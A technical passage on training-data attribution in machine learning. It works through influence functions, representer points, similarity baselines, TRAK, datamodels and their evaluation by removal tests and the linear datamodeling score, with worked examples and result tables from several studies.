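The correction can change the sign of a score. Suppose the two entries of the hidden state usually rise and fall together in the training data, so that, up to a constant, H has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its inverse has about 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 elsewhere. For the query (1, 0) and example C at (0.6, 0.8), the plain dot product is 0.6, while the corrected one is 2.78 × 0.6 − 2.22 × 0.8, or about −0.11. C now slightly harms the query, although both belong to class 1. Giving C more weight makes the model rely more on the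 second entry. Because the other training examples contain both entries, fitting them then reduces the weight on the first entry to compensate, and the query has only the first entry.

Koh and Liang saw this happen with a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s using raw pixels. They removed two parts of the influence formula, first separately and then together, and compared the results with the full version. Without the training example's error, the formula overestimated the influence of many images that the model already classified confidently. Without H⁻¹, it scored every image with the query's label as helpful and every other image as harmful, because pixel values, and therefore their dot products, are never negative. The harmful 7s described earlier appear only when H⁻¹ is included. Without either part, the formula tracked influence poorly.

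H also accounts for redundancy. Ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights, has an exact solution that shows how. Suppose the training data consist of n identical examples, each with input 1 and target 1, and the model is a single weight w. Training minimises n(1 − w)² + w², where the last term is the penalty. The best weight is w = n/(n + 1), which is also the prediction for a query with input 1. Removing one copy changes the prediction by

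n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n(n + 1))

| Copies | Prediction | Change if one copy goes | Influence-function estimate | Similarity of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 1 |

With 49 copies of an example, removing one copy has about 1,200 times less effect than removing a lone example, yet the copy's similarity to the query is still 1. The influence-function estimate for one of n copies is 1/(n + 1)², where one factor of 1/(n + 1) is the error left on each copy and the other is the inverse curvature. For a lone example, the estimate is half the true value, because influence functions assume a small change and removing that example removes the entire training set.

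The similarity score here badly mispredicts what happens when one document is removed, but it works well for finding everything that supports the answer. Deleting all the examples with similarity 1 lowers the prediction from 0.98 to 0. Influence scores would understate this drop, because the 49 individual effects add up to only 0.02.

### Representer points

One can put the missing errors back without computing influence functions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network whose last layer has a penalty λ on its squared weights. When training has settled, the gradient of the average loss and the gradient of the penalty must cancel:

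(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0

Solving for W gives W = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢᵀ, where αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ)/(2λn). The weights of the last layer are thus a sum of the training examples' hidden states, each multiplied by its prediction error. Multiplying by the query's hidden state h gives the query's score for class c:

s_c = Σᵢ αᵢ_c (hᵢ · h)

The formula is exact if training has reached such a point. Each training example contributes its similarity to the query times a weight that is positive if the example belongs to class c and negative if it does not. For class 1 in the example with A, B and C, the contributions are 0.2, −0.8 and 0.3, before division by 2λn. They rank the examples C, A, B, the same order as the gradient scores, because with two classes the query's own error only rescales the scores.

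With the negative weights, the formula can find training examples that resemble the test example but count against the prediction. Yeh and colleagues examined an animal classifier that mistook 12 of 181 antelope photographs for deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest negative contributors. Each showed antelopes alongside another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and carried the other animal's label. A ranking by similarity alone could also have retrieved these images, but it would have counted them as support for the prediction.

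The method is quick. For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to reproduce the network's outputs, which took about seven seconds on CIFAR-10. Each query then took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. Pruthi and colleagues object that the refitted model is a different model, so its influences may not match those of the original. They also note that the method explains the query's score rather than its loss, and that it is unclear how to extend it to lower layers.

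A representer value is a training example's share of the prediction, which differs from its counterfactual influence. In the ridge regression with 49 copies, each copy's share is 0.02, and the shares add up to the prediction, 0.98. Removing one copy changes the prediction by only 0.0004, a fiftieth of its share, because the shares of the other 48 rise to make up most of the difference.

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) keeps the form of the representer formula but computes the weights differently. It replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it or on its wrong side. All other examples get a weight of exactly zero, so the explanation for a query involves fewer examples.

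Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, give a reason to expect this form in general. They list five conditions on attribution scores, including that a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other. They prove that any scores meeting all five must be the product of a weight for the training example, which does not depend on the query, and a similarity between the example and the query. Cosine similarity alone meets all five conditions, since every weight can equal 1. It fails a sixth, that the scores for a query add up to the model's output, because a sum of cosines leaves out the labels the model was trained on.

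### A similarity defined by training

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, go in the other direction and derive similarity from what training does. Two inputs are similar, on their definition, if the network has trouble changing its output for one without changing its output for the other. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, before any comparison with a label. The smallest parameter change that raises f(x) by a small amount ε is ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². The output for another input x′ then changes by approximately

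ε (∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

This measure is asymmetric. If the output gradients are (1, 0) for x and (3, 0) for x′, raising f(x) by 0.1 raises f(x′) by 0.3, but raising f(x′) by 0.1 raises f(x) by only about 0.03. Dividing the inner product of the gradients by both their lengths instead gives their cosine, which is symmetric and stays between −1 and 1.

The researchers deliberately leave the loss and the Hessian out of their similarity measure. They had trained a network to align building maps with satellite images, using maps that were themselves badly aligned. The network's alignments had a median error of 3.5 pixels, compared with 18 for the maps it learned from. The researchers explain that label errors average out over similar inputs, so they needed to count similar inputs. With noisy labels, the loss gradients at the end of training mostly reflect the remaining noise, and so would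 a similarity measure built on them.

For a simple network, the dot product of two inputs' gradients is a weighted sum over activations, where each weight depends on how much the activation affects the output for both inputs. Ordinary activation similarity uses fixed weights that someone has to choose. If only the last layer can change, ∇f(x) is just the hidden state h, and the cosine between two inputs' gradients is RepSim. This is the best theoretical case for RepSim. RepSim then measures how strongly a change to the last layer's output for one example carries over to the other. It doesn't measure whether training on the first example causes such a change, or the change's direction or size. Examples A and B have identical inputs, so Charpiat and colleagues' measure also gives both a similarity of 1.

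Tsai and colleagues tested how much is lost by considering only the last layer. They gave every method the same weights, which were each example's prediction errors summed over all of training. They then removed up to 10% of the training data, choosing the examples with the most negative scores for a test input, retrained the model, and measured how much the input's score for the correct class rose on average.

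| Data | Hidden-state similarity × errors | All-layer gradient similarity × errors | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.44 | 3.52 | −0.50 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2.26 | 3.26 | 0.14 |
| Toxic comments | 1.34 | 2.08 | 0.15 |
| News (AG News) | 2.14 | 2.56 | 0.19 |

On the digits, the difference is well within the margin of error. On the other data, hidden states lose between a sixth and a third of the effect but remain far better than chance. Hidden-state similarity with the errors restored therefore found many of the harmful examples in these small networks. Without the errors, its scores are negative only when two hidden states point in opposing directions. Summing the errors over training also worked better than using the finished model's errors, giving 3.52 rather than 2.41 on the digits with the all-layer gradients.

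### When similarity should approximate influence

The algebra implies that similarity ranks examples by influence when four conditions hold. First, the candidates share the query's label, which makes the error factor positive. Second, the model's errors on them are about equally large. Third, few of them are redundant, and the curvature is roughly the same in all the directions that matter. Fourth, training changes only the last layer. Influence is then a constant times h · h′, and cosine gives the same ranking if the hidden states have similar lengths.

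A linear classifier trained on top of a frozen network meets the last condition exactly, and a user can meet the first by ranking only examples from the query's class. The second is easy to check because the forward pass that produces the hidden states also produces the last layer's errors. Fine-tuning a language model on documents usually violates several of the conditions. Each position has its own next token as a label, the model predicts some tokens almost perfectly and others hardly at all, documents repeat one another, and training changes many layers. Similarity may still correlate with influence in this setting, but only experiments can show how well. Pezeshkpour and colleagues state that there is "no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all".

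Using hidden states has a partial justification that using external embeddings lacks. The vector h appears in the formula because the model under study multiplies it by weights that training adjusts. A vector from another model is not a factor in any of this model's gradients, so no condition on labels, errors or redundancy lets us derive influence from embedding similarity. Embedding similarity can track influence only if the two models happen to treat the same texts as alike. Embedding the answer along with the prompt separates documents that give opposite answers, though probably not by much, and the score still has no sign to show which document is harmful.

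## Does similarity predict what happens when a model is retrained?

When researchers delete several hundred of a query's nearest neighbours and retrain the model, its prediction for that query usually gets worse. In one test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, deleting the neighbours worsened the prediction about as much as deleting examples chosen with influence functions. But similarity scores are poor at predicting the outputs of models trained on random halves of the data, although plain gradient scores are often no better. The removal tests came first, so similarity looked like a stronger baseline in 2021 than it did by 2024.

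### Deleting neighbours from a text classifier

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two tasks. On SST, it classified film-review sentences as positive or negative, with 6,920 training sentences. On MNLI, it classified how two sentences relate, with 10,000 training pairs. For each method and each of 50 test items per task, the researchers deleted the 50 or the 500 highest-scoring training examples, retrained the model, and measured how much the probability of the originally predicted class fell. The table shows the average drop.

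| Method | SST, 50 deleted | SST, 500 deleted | MNLI, 50 deleted | MNLI, 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Hidden states, Euclidean | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Hidden states, cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Hidden states, dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.273 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
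| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |

No method is best in every setting. With 500 deletions on SST, Euclidean similarity and influence functions differ by 0.014, which means little because random deletion alone has a standard deviation of about 0.02. On MNLI, the gradient dot product and influence functions clearly outperform cosine, the best of the similarity measures. With only 50 deletions, the order on MNLI reverses, and all three similarity measures have some effect while influence functions do no better than random deletion.

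The gradient methods in this test used only BERT's last linear layer, since using more layers made them slow and unstable. The test therefore compared similarity with scores computed from the same hidden states. Influence functions over the top five layers ranked examples much as the last-layer version did, but that check still left out the lower layers.

A large fall in probability doesn't prove that a method found examples specific to the query. In a separate check, the researchers used each training sentence as a query and recorded where it appeared in its own ranking. On SST, Euclidean and cosine similarity always ranked it first. Influence functions did so 0.01% of the time, because a few training examples with very large gradients topped the ranking for any query. Influence functions therefore probably selected many of the same sentences for different test items, yet deleting them still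 lowered the probability by 0.526. Five hundred sentences are 7% of the SST training set, or about 14% of one class if the classes are equal in size. Removing that many sentences from one class may cause some of the fall, regardless of which ones are removed. Deleting the examples chosen for a different query of the same class would have tested this.

The study also repeated each ranking with a randomly initialised network, a sanity check that Hanawa and colleagues had proposed. Scores from an untrained network contain no information about what training did, so their rank correlation with the trained network's scores should be near zero. On SST, the correlation was between 0.005 and 0.056 for the three similarity measures, −0.296 for influence functions, −0.290 for the gradient dot product and −0.021 for gradient cosine. On MNLI, every method fell between −0.002 and 0.053. A ranking that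 passes this check depends on training but may still be wrong. The similarity and gradient rankings agreed only modestly, so the two groups of methods probably lowered the probability by deleting partly different examples.

### How few deletions flip a prediction?

In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues set a harder task: find the smallest number of training images that must be deleted before retrained networks misclassify a test image that a classifier gets right. For each method, they deleted the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 images, and trained 10 to 20 networks without them. They recorded the average margin (the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class) and interpolated to estimate how many deletions would bring it to zero. When they checked the estimates for datamodels by retraining again, only 67% of the test images were misclassified. Deleting 20% more training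 images than estimated raised this to 92%.

On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, datamodels needed fewer than 40 deletions to flip the predictions for a fifth of the test images. The best of the other methods needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed over 90% of the datamodel estimates but only about 60% of the other methods' estimates.

The researchers compared datamodels with TracIn, influence functions on the last layer, distance between final hidden states, and random selection of images from the same class. Of these four alternatives, TracIn had the largest average effect on the margin, and hidden-state distance had the second largest. Removing similar images had more effect than removing random images of the same class, so the effect did not come only from having fewer images of that class. It was still far weaker than the effect of removing the images that datamodels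 chose.

Changing how similarity was computed did not close the gap with datamodels. Cosine and a distance that corrects for correlations between entries had much the same effect as Euclidean distance, while the unnormalised dot product did poorly. Averaging the neighbour rankings of up to 1,000 networks made no discernible difference. This suggests that datamodels, which draw on hundreds of thousands of networks, don't do better simply because they average out the quirks of each one.

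The images with the largest datamodel weights do look like the test image. Those with positive weights usually belong to its class, and those with negative weights to another class. Influential images tend to be similar to the test image, but many similar images have little influence, so ranking by distance doesn't separate the influential images from the rest. Datamodels also predicted the effect of deleting training images, including nearest neighbours. Across all the kinds of deletion tested on CIFAR-10, predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. The weaker effect of deleting neighbours is therefore unlikely to be due to chance variation in retraining.

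Park and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 with CLIP, a type of model that learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They trained it on captioned photographs and chose 100 image–caption pairs as queries. For each pair, they deleted 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and trained ten new models. They measured the cosine similarity between the query's image and caption vectors, scaled by the spread of these similarities across the dataset. Deleting the query's nearest neighbours lowered this value by 0.11, and deleting the examples TRAK chose lowered it by 0.36. Deleting TracIn's choices had no significant effect.

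One of their queries shows why the lists differ. The nearest neighbours of a photograph of giraffes all showed giraffes. But the query's caption did not mention giraffes, and TRAK gave high scores to training examples whose captions contained "a couple of animals", whatever the pictures showed. For another query, the nearest neighbour was a photograph of a polar bear with a negative TRAK score, meaning that it made the query's image-caption pair harder to learn.

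In 2024, Bae and colleagues ran removal tests on clothing images, CIFAR-10, sentence pairs, and rotated digits that a network learned in two stages. For each of 100 test items, they deleted sets of training examples in up to six sizes and retrained three times per size, for up to 1,800 runs per method. Their own method, SOURCE, uses a few saved checkpoints to estimate how changing one example's weight affects the rest of training. It was better than RepSim and the other baselines at finding examples whose removal caused a misclassification.

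Embeddings from a separate model have done better in removal tests on images. Singla and colleagues (2023), whose work Bae and colleagues discuss, ranked training images by their closeness in the embedding space of a self-supervised network, which is trained without labels. They used binary search to look for the smallest deletion that flips a prediction, and found the embeddings competitive with methods that need far more computation. The poor results from one classifier's hidden states therefore may not hold for other measures of visual similarity.

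### Predicting the outputs of random subsets

Similarity does much worse on the linear datamodeling score (LDS). When Park and colleagues introduced the score, they tested the dot product of two final hidden states, made negative if the training example and the query had different labels. This adjustment gives similarity a crude version of the sign it otherwise lacks. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples. They concluded that similarity could not make meaningful counterfactual predictions for the networks they studied, which included image classifiers and a fine-tuned BERT.

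Several gradient methods did little better than similarity. On CIFAR-10, TracIn had an LDS of 0.056 and influence functions on the last layer had 0.037, while TRAK reached 0.271 with 20 trained networks. TracIn uses gradients, and influence functions also use a Hessian, but both predicted almost nothing about retraining.

Bae and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger versions of the gradient methods, including influence functions that covered most of the network. Their tasks ranged from predicting the strength of concrete to language modelling with GPT-2, an early model with about 120 million parameters. RepSim used the cosine between final hidden states. When each method used a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than RepSim and the other baselines on every task. The table shows the results for a small network that classifies clothing images. In the right-hand column,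 each method combines scores from ten separately trained networks.

| Method | LDS, one network | LDS, ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

RepSim's margin of error is 0.02, so its score is barely above zero. Influence functions and TRAK improve greatly with ten networks, because averaging removes errors that differ from one network to the next. RepSim hardly changes, so its errors seem to be much the same in every network, which would happen if the formula itself lacked something. Researchers have since measured the LDS of hidden states and embeddings on instruction-tuned language models, and the results bear on whether an embedding can be trained to predict influence.

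An experiment by Park and colleagues helps separate the effect of the hidden states from the effect of the formula that uses them. They built a version of TRAK that replaces its gradients with final hidden states but keeps the rest of the method, which corrects for redundancy and weights each training example by how unsure the model is about it. Each version in the table averages over 100 models.

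| Task | TRAK with hidden states | TRAK with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | 0.198 | 0.516 |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 0.120 | 0.413 |
| Question answering with BERT | 0.195 | 0.589 |

Hidden states thus contain usable information about influence, more than the earlier gradient methods extracted in the same study. But they capture less than half of what the gradients do, and only with many models. With a single model, the hidden-state version had an LDS of 0.006.

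On the cats and dogs, removing only the weight for the model's uncertainty from the gradient version lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.391. Removing only the redundancy correction lowered it to 0.056. Plain similarity lacks both, and the correction matters far more here. This is hard to reconcile with the BERT results of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who found that influence functions and gradient dot products ranked examples similarly and suggested that the Hessian might be unnecessary. Their evidence came from the top layers of a fine-tuned model and from large deletions, whereas the LDS evaluates scores across the whole training set, where errors in correcting for redundancy are more likely to show up.

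### Pixels and CLIP vectors for image generators

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, tested similarity on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Such models often have no class labels, so the output to predict was the model's loss on an image. The similarity baselines compared either raw pixels or vectors from a separate CLIP model, without using the diffusion model. The researchers trained generators on CIFAR-10 and on 5,000 images from two of its classes, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings in two or five styles. The table gives the LDS for real images held out of training.

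| Method | CIFAR, two classes | CIFAR, ten classes | Art, two styles | Art, five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel cosine | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CLIP cosine | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| TRAK | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

On the small photographs, comparing pixels predicted the results of retraining slightly better than comparing gradients. On the paintings, gradients did better than CLIP, and pixels were nearly useless. The methods in the last two rows, which also use gradients but correct for redundancy, did much better on all four datasets. For images the model had generated, the kind a user would normally want to trace, CLIP cosine scored between 0.02 and 0.09.

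Similarity can narrow down the candidates even when its scores predict retraining poorly. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues used CLIP to select the 1,000 training images closest to the query, computed their own score only for those, and set all other scores to zero. They report that this shortcut works.

One can also test attribution by adding data. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) uses generators adapted to chosen images, which must therefore have influenced the adapted generators' output. It checks whether a set of image features ranks the chosen images above random training images. CLIP features and DINO features, which come from a self-supervised network, did well above chance, but the paper warns that visual similarity is not the same as influence. The test probably favours similarity, because adapting a generator to a few images tends to make its output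 resemble them.

### Why the two tests disagree

The LDS, unlike a removal test, depends on every score. Suppose that a model's output is a sum of contributions, where training example i adds tᵢ whenever it is present, and let sᵢ be its attribution score. Over random subsets that contain a fraction α of the n examples, the covariance between the predicted and the actual outputs is

α(1 − α) · n/(n − 1) · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄)

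where s̄ and t̄ are averages over the training set. The variances of the two sums contain the same factor in front, so it cancels when we compute their correlation. What remains is the ordinary correlation between scores and contributions across all the training examples. The LDS uses ranks, which changes little when the subsets are large. An example far from the query therefore counts as much as a close one, and a wrong sign or a wrong relative size lowers the score wherever it occurs.

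A method can pass the removal test perfectly and still have a low LDS. In a made-up case with 1,000 training examples, 50 are close neighbours of the query, with a cosine of 0.9, and each raises the output by 1. The other 950 have cosines spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Half of them raise the output by 0.5 and half lower it by 0.5, regardless of their cosine. Deleting the 50 most similar examples lowers the output by 50, the largest fall that any 50 deletions could cause. But the correlation between cosines and contributions is only about 0.2, and so is the LDS.

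Two errors cause the low score. First, differences in cosine among the 950 distant examples add variation to the predictions that is unrelated to the output. Setting those cosines to zero doubles the correlation to about 0.4. Second, the distant examples have real effects whose signs and sizes similarity cannot predict, and this accounts for the rest of the shortfall. In a real training set, some close neighbours are also harmful, which lowers the correlation further.

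Redundant examples affect the two tests differently. In the earlier ridge regression with 49 identical examples, deleting all of them lowers the prediction from 0.98 to 0. A random half of the data usually contains between 18 and 31 of the copies, which gives predictions between about 0.95 and 0.97. Deleting the nearest neighbours removes the whole group of redundant examples, which random halves almost never do. The small differences between those halves are hard to distinguish from the effects of other examples and the randomness of training.

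Which result matters depends on the intended use. Similarity may work reasonably well for removing a topic from the data if deleting hundreds of examples is acceptable, as the BERT results suggest. But the hidden states of an image classifier give a poor short list of the examples that mattered most, as the test with flipped predictions showed. Summed similarity scores also poorly predict how a model would behave after an arbitrary change to its training set.

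### Why researchers delete groups of examples

Deleting a single example and retraining is a poor test of any attribution method, because the randomness of training can hide its effect. When Bae and colleagues computed the LDS on training sets that each lacked just one example, the scores dropped sharply for every method, including those that did well on random halves of the training data.

As a rough calculation, suppose that deleting one example changes the model's log-odds for the right answer by 0.01, and that separate runs on identical data have a standard deviation of 0.5. If we average R runs with the example and R without it, the difference has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/R). To reduce this to 0.005, half the effect, we need 20,000 runs on each side. But if 400 examples each have this effect and the effects add up, deleting all of them changes the log-odds by 4, which is large enough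 to see in a single run.

Even large deletions need to be compared with random ones. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) retrained an image generator from scratch after deleting some of its 100,000 training images, then measured the loss on pictures that the original model had produced. The loss rose by 0.0035 whether 500, 1,000 or 4,000 random images were deleted. If the missing images had caused the rise, it should have grown with the number deleted. The more likely cause is the retraining itself, since a picture made by one model will usually fit another slightly less well. Deleting the images an attribution method selects is therefore evidence for the method only if the loss rises by more than this amount.

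*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) includes this correction in its measure. It generates an image before and after deleting the examples a method chose, computes the similarity between the two versions, and reports it relative to the median similarity after random deletions.

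## Do similarity and gradient methods pick the same examples?

Similarity and gradient methods usually pick different examples. In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve attribution methods on the same fine-tuned language models and found a negligible correlation between gradient rankings and embedding rankings. Because comparing rankings requires no retraining, they could cover far more methods and models than most removal tests do. However, agreement between two methods does not show that either is correct.

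### Twelve methods on 35 models

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each of five datasets: maths problems, coding problems, questions about a passage, a broad mixture of instructions, and a fact-tracing set with documents altered to make attribution harder. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small add-on matrices. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents.

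The methods belong to four families. The first uses gradients and includes raw gradients, gradients scaled to length 1, Adam updates and gradients corrected with an approximate Hessian. The second uses the model's internal states and includes RepSim and the attention vectors described earlier. The third uses separate embedding models. The fourth uses word overlap, measured with BM25, a standard search score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

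The first of three measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the vector spaces behind the scores. For each method, one centres the document vectors and makes a table, K, of the dot products between every pair of documents. CKA is the cosine between two methods' tables, treating each as one long vector:

CKA(K, K′) = (K · K′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

The first measure equals 1 if the two methods place the documents in the same arrangement, even if one uses millions of numbers per document and the other a few thousand. The second is the Spearman correlation between the two methods' full rankings. The third, cross-method predictability, uses 2,000 random pairs of documents per query. A logistic regression with a single weight predicts from one method's scores which document in each pair the other method ranks higher, and guessing would be right half the time.

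Methods from the same family mostly clustered together. Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families, and the only pairs from different families to exceed 0.65 paired an embedding model with BM25. Two methods in the same family can still disagree. Adam updates predicted the Hessian-based method's choices with an accuracy of only 0.56 on the instruction mixture and 11 to 20 points higher on the other datasets, for an average of at most about 0.72.

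Full rankings agreed less. The embedding models were the only family whose members ranked documents similarly, and a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list showed the same pattern. The correlations were considerably lower than those Pezeshkpour and colleagues found for BERT in 2021.

These patterns held across models and datasets. Schoenegger and Roth arranged the methods in a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar ones, and the trees for different conditions had correlations of 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the measure. But a tree built from CKA was almost uncorrelated with one built from Spearman correlations (0.05). For instance, BM25 and the attention vectors had fairly similar vector spaces but ranked documents differently. CKA depends most on the directions in which documents vary most, such as length or language, and these may matter little for ranking documents against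 a particular query.

### What the nearest neighbours had in common

Schoenegger and Roth also read the five nearest neighbours that four of the methods each found with Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model. For each dataset and pair of methods, they picked the documents on which the two lists overlapped most and least, which gave 60 comparisons. The table gives the number of shared neighbours, out of five, in the cases of greatest overlap.

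| Methods compared | Facts | Maths | Code | Passages | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and BM25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients and Nemotron embeddings | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradients and RepSim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| BM25 and Nemotron embeddings | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| BM25 and RepSim | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron embeddings and RepSim | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

On four of the five datasets, gradients and BM25 never shared more than one neighbour. The other pairs of methods overlapped more, but these are the highest overlaps among many documents, so typical overlap must be lower.

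The answers in gradient neighbours often had the same form as the query's answer. For one maths problem, the gradient neighbours broke the solution into subproblems, as the query did, while RepSim's neighbours did not. For several coding queries, the gradient neighbours shared a layout with one another but had no obvious connection to the task. For one refusal in the instruction data, gradients and RepSim shared four of five neighbours, all of which used almost the same refusal phrase. Some neighbour lists mixed refusals with documents about the model's knowledge cutoff date, which cover a different subject but also teach the model to give a set response. BM25 often matched documents on repeated templates, such as the description of a persona at the start of a prompt.

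### Gradients and answer format

A controlled experiment supports the impression that gradients depend on an example's form. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats. For instance, a grade-school maths problem could become a true-or-false question, a multiple-choice question with four lettered options, or a question to be answered in JSON, a structured data format. Task and format therefore varied independently across the 35 resulting datasets. Kim, Jung and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 examples from each dataset. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all pairs with one example from each.

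Some datasets have noisier gradients than others, which lowers their average cosine with everything. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues divided the average cosine between datasets A and B by the square root of c_A × c_B, where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each dataset. If c_A and c_B are 0.1 and 0.4 and the average cosine between the datasets is 0.08, the corrected value is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

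Datasets with the same type of answer but different tasks had a corrected cosine near 0.4, while those with the same task but different types of answer were near 0, no more alike than datasets that shared neither. The pattern appeared in eight models from four families, and from early pre-training through instruction tuning. Shared vocabulary does not fully explain it, because the comparison excluded the layers that store a vector for each token, and choosing among A to D still resembled choosing among 1 to 4.

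The design probably favours format, because the loss in a multiple-choice question covers only the chosen letter, so the gradient can reflect little of the answer's content. The controlled formats did not include long free-text answers, and the results may differ for documents like those in the invented-function experiments. An average over 4,096 pairs can also be near zero even if a few pairs align strongly, and attribution depends on those few.

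The same preference appears in data that researchers have selected. LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data, picked 13,533 examples from a pool of about 270,000 for each of three benchmarks. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool, but that raised their share only from 0.9% to about 3%. Length changed more, with long answers falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection. Kim and colleagues found a similar preference for worked reasoning when the target benchmark used it (2.4 times its share of the pool) and for short answers when the target used those (1.9 times).

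Rewording the examples that represent a target task changes which training examples LESS selects, even when the content stays the same. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) tested five rewordings. With Llama 2 7B, two selections shared roughly 65% of their examples on average over five benchmarks, and with Qwen3 4B, roughly 57%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, they shared about 37% and 31% respectively. Combining gradients from one carefully chosen middle layer with an embedding ranking made the selections more consistent, but most of the improvement came from using that layer.

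In Schoenegger and Roth's examples, embeddings from a separate model were often better than gradients at finding documents on the same subject, so gradients don't supply the meaning that similarity misses. But favoring examples in the same format is not necessarily an error in attribution. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on data in the target's format often raises benchmark scores. If a model gives its answer as a letter because it trained on thousands of lettered answers, those examples influenced the output, whatever their subject.

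### Does pairwise agreement explain similar results?

Some earlier studies found that methods from different families did about equally well on practical tasks, while others found little correlation between their rankings. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods may agree on which of two documents is more relevant without agreeing on the full order. They ran no practical tasks and leave this hypothesis for others to test.

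Their own numbers are evidence against it. If two rankings put a fraction a of all document pairs in the same order, their Kendall correlation, another measure of rank agreement, is 2a − 1 (ignoring ties). Agreement on random pairs is therefore much the same as correlation between full rankings. The main difference is that the weight in the logistic regression can be negative, so a ranking that exactly reverses another counts as a perfect predictor of it. Choosing data with the reversed ranking would select the worst examples first.

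This may also explain a puzzling result from a comparison of two gradient methods. Schoenegger and Roth report that gradient similarity predicts the Hessian-based method's pairwise choices well, even though the rank correlation is negligible. The two rankings may run in the same direction for some queries and in opposite directions for others, so that the correlations cancel out on average. This is more likely than Schoenegger and Roth's explanation, that the Hessian changes the scores but preserves information about pairwise relevance, because the correlation would be high if the Hessian preserved the order of most pairs.

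Practical tasks usually depend on the top of the ranking. The table shows the estimated overlap between two methods' top 5% at different levels of pairwise accuracy. The estimates assume that the rankings run in the same direction and that the two sets of scores are jointly normal, which is only loosely true of real scores.

| Pairwise accuracy | Kendall correlation | Share of top 5% in common |
|---|---|---|
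| 0.50 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.56 | 0.12 | about 10% |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | about 22% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | about 40% |

Since gradient and similarity methods stayed at or below 0.65, they would share at most about a fifth of their top examples. This overlap is well above chance, but too small to explain equal performance.

The methods also don't always perform equally well. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) searched a pool of about 10,000 conversations for 66 toxic ones and measured average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. LESS reached 0.66, a separate embedding model 0.54 and RepSim 0.40. DataInf, an influence-function method for LoRA, reached 0.15, although it belongs to the same family as LESS. Schoenegger and Roth based their Hessian correction on DataInf's formula, so their suggestion that methods within a family are partly interchangeable needs caution.

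Two methods can score alike on one measure even when they pick different examples. When Kachler and colleagues traced facts to training examples, RepSim and LESS ranked the first correct example about equally high, with mean reciprocal ranks of 0.79 and 0.77. But LESS's top 50 included 50% of the correct examples, while RepSim's included 38%. Two methods can also perform equally well with different selections if many examples contain the same information.

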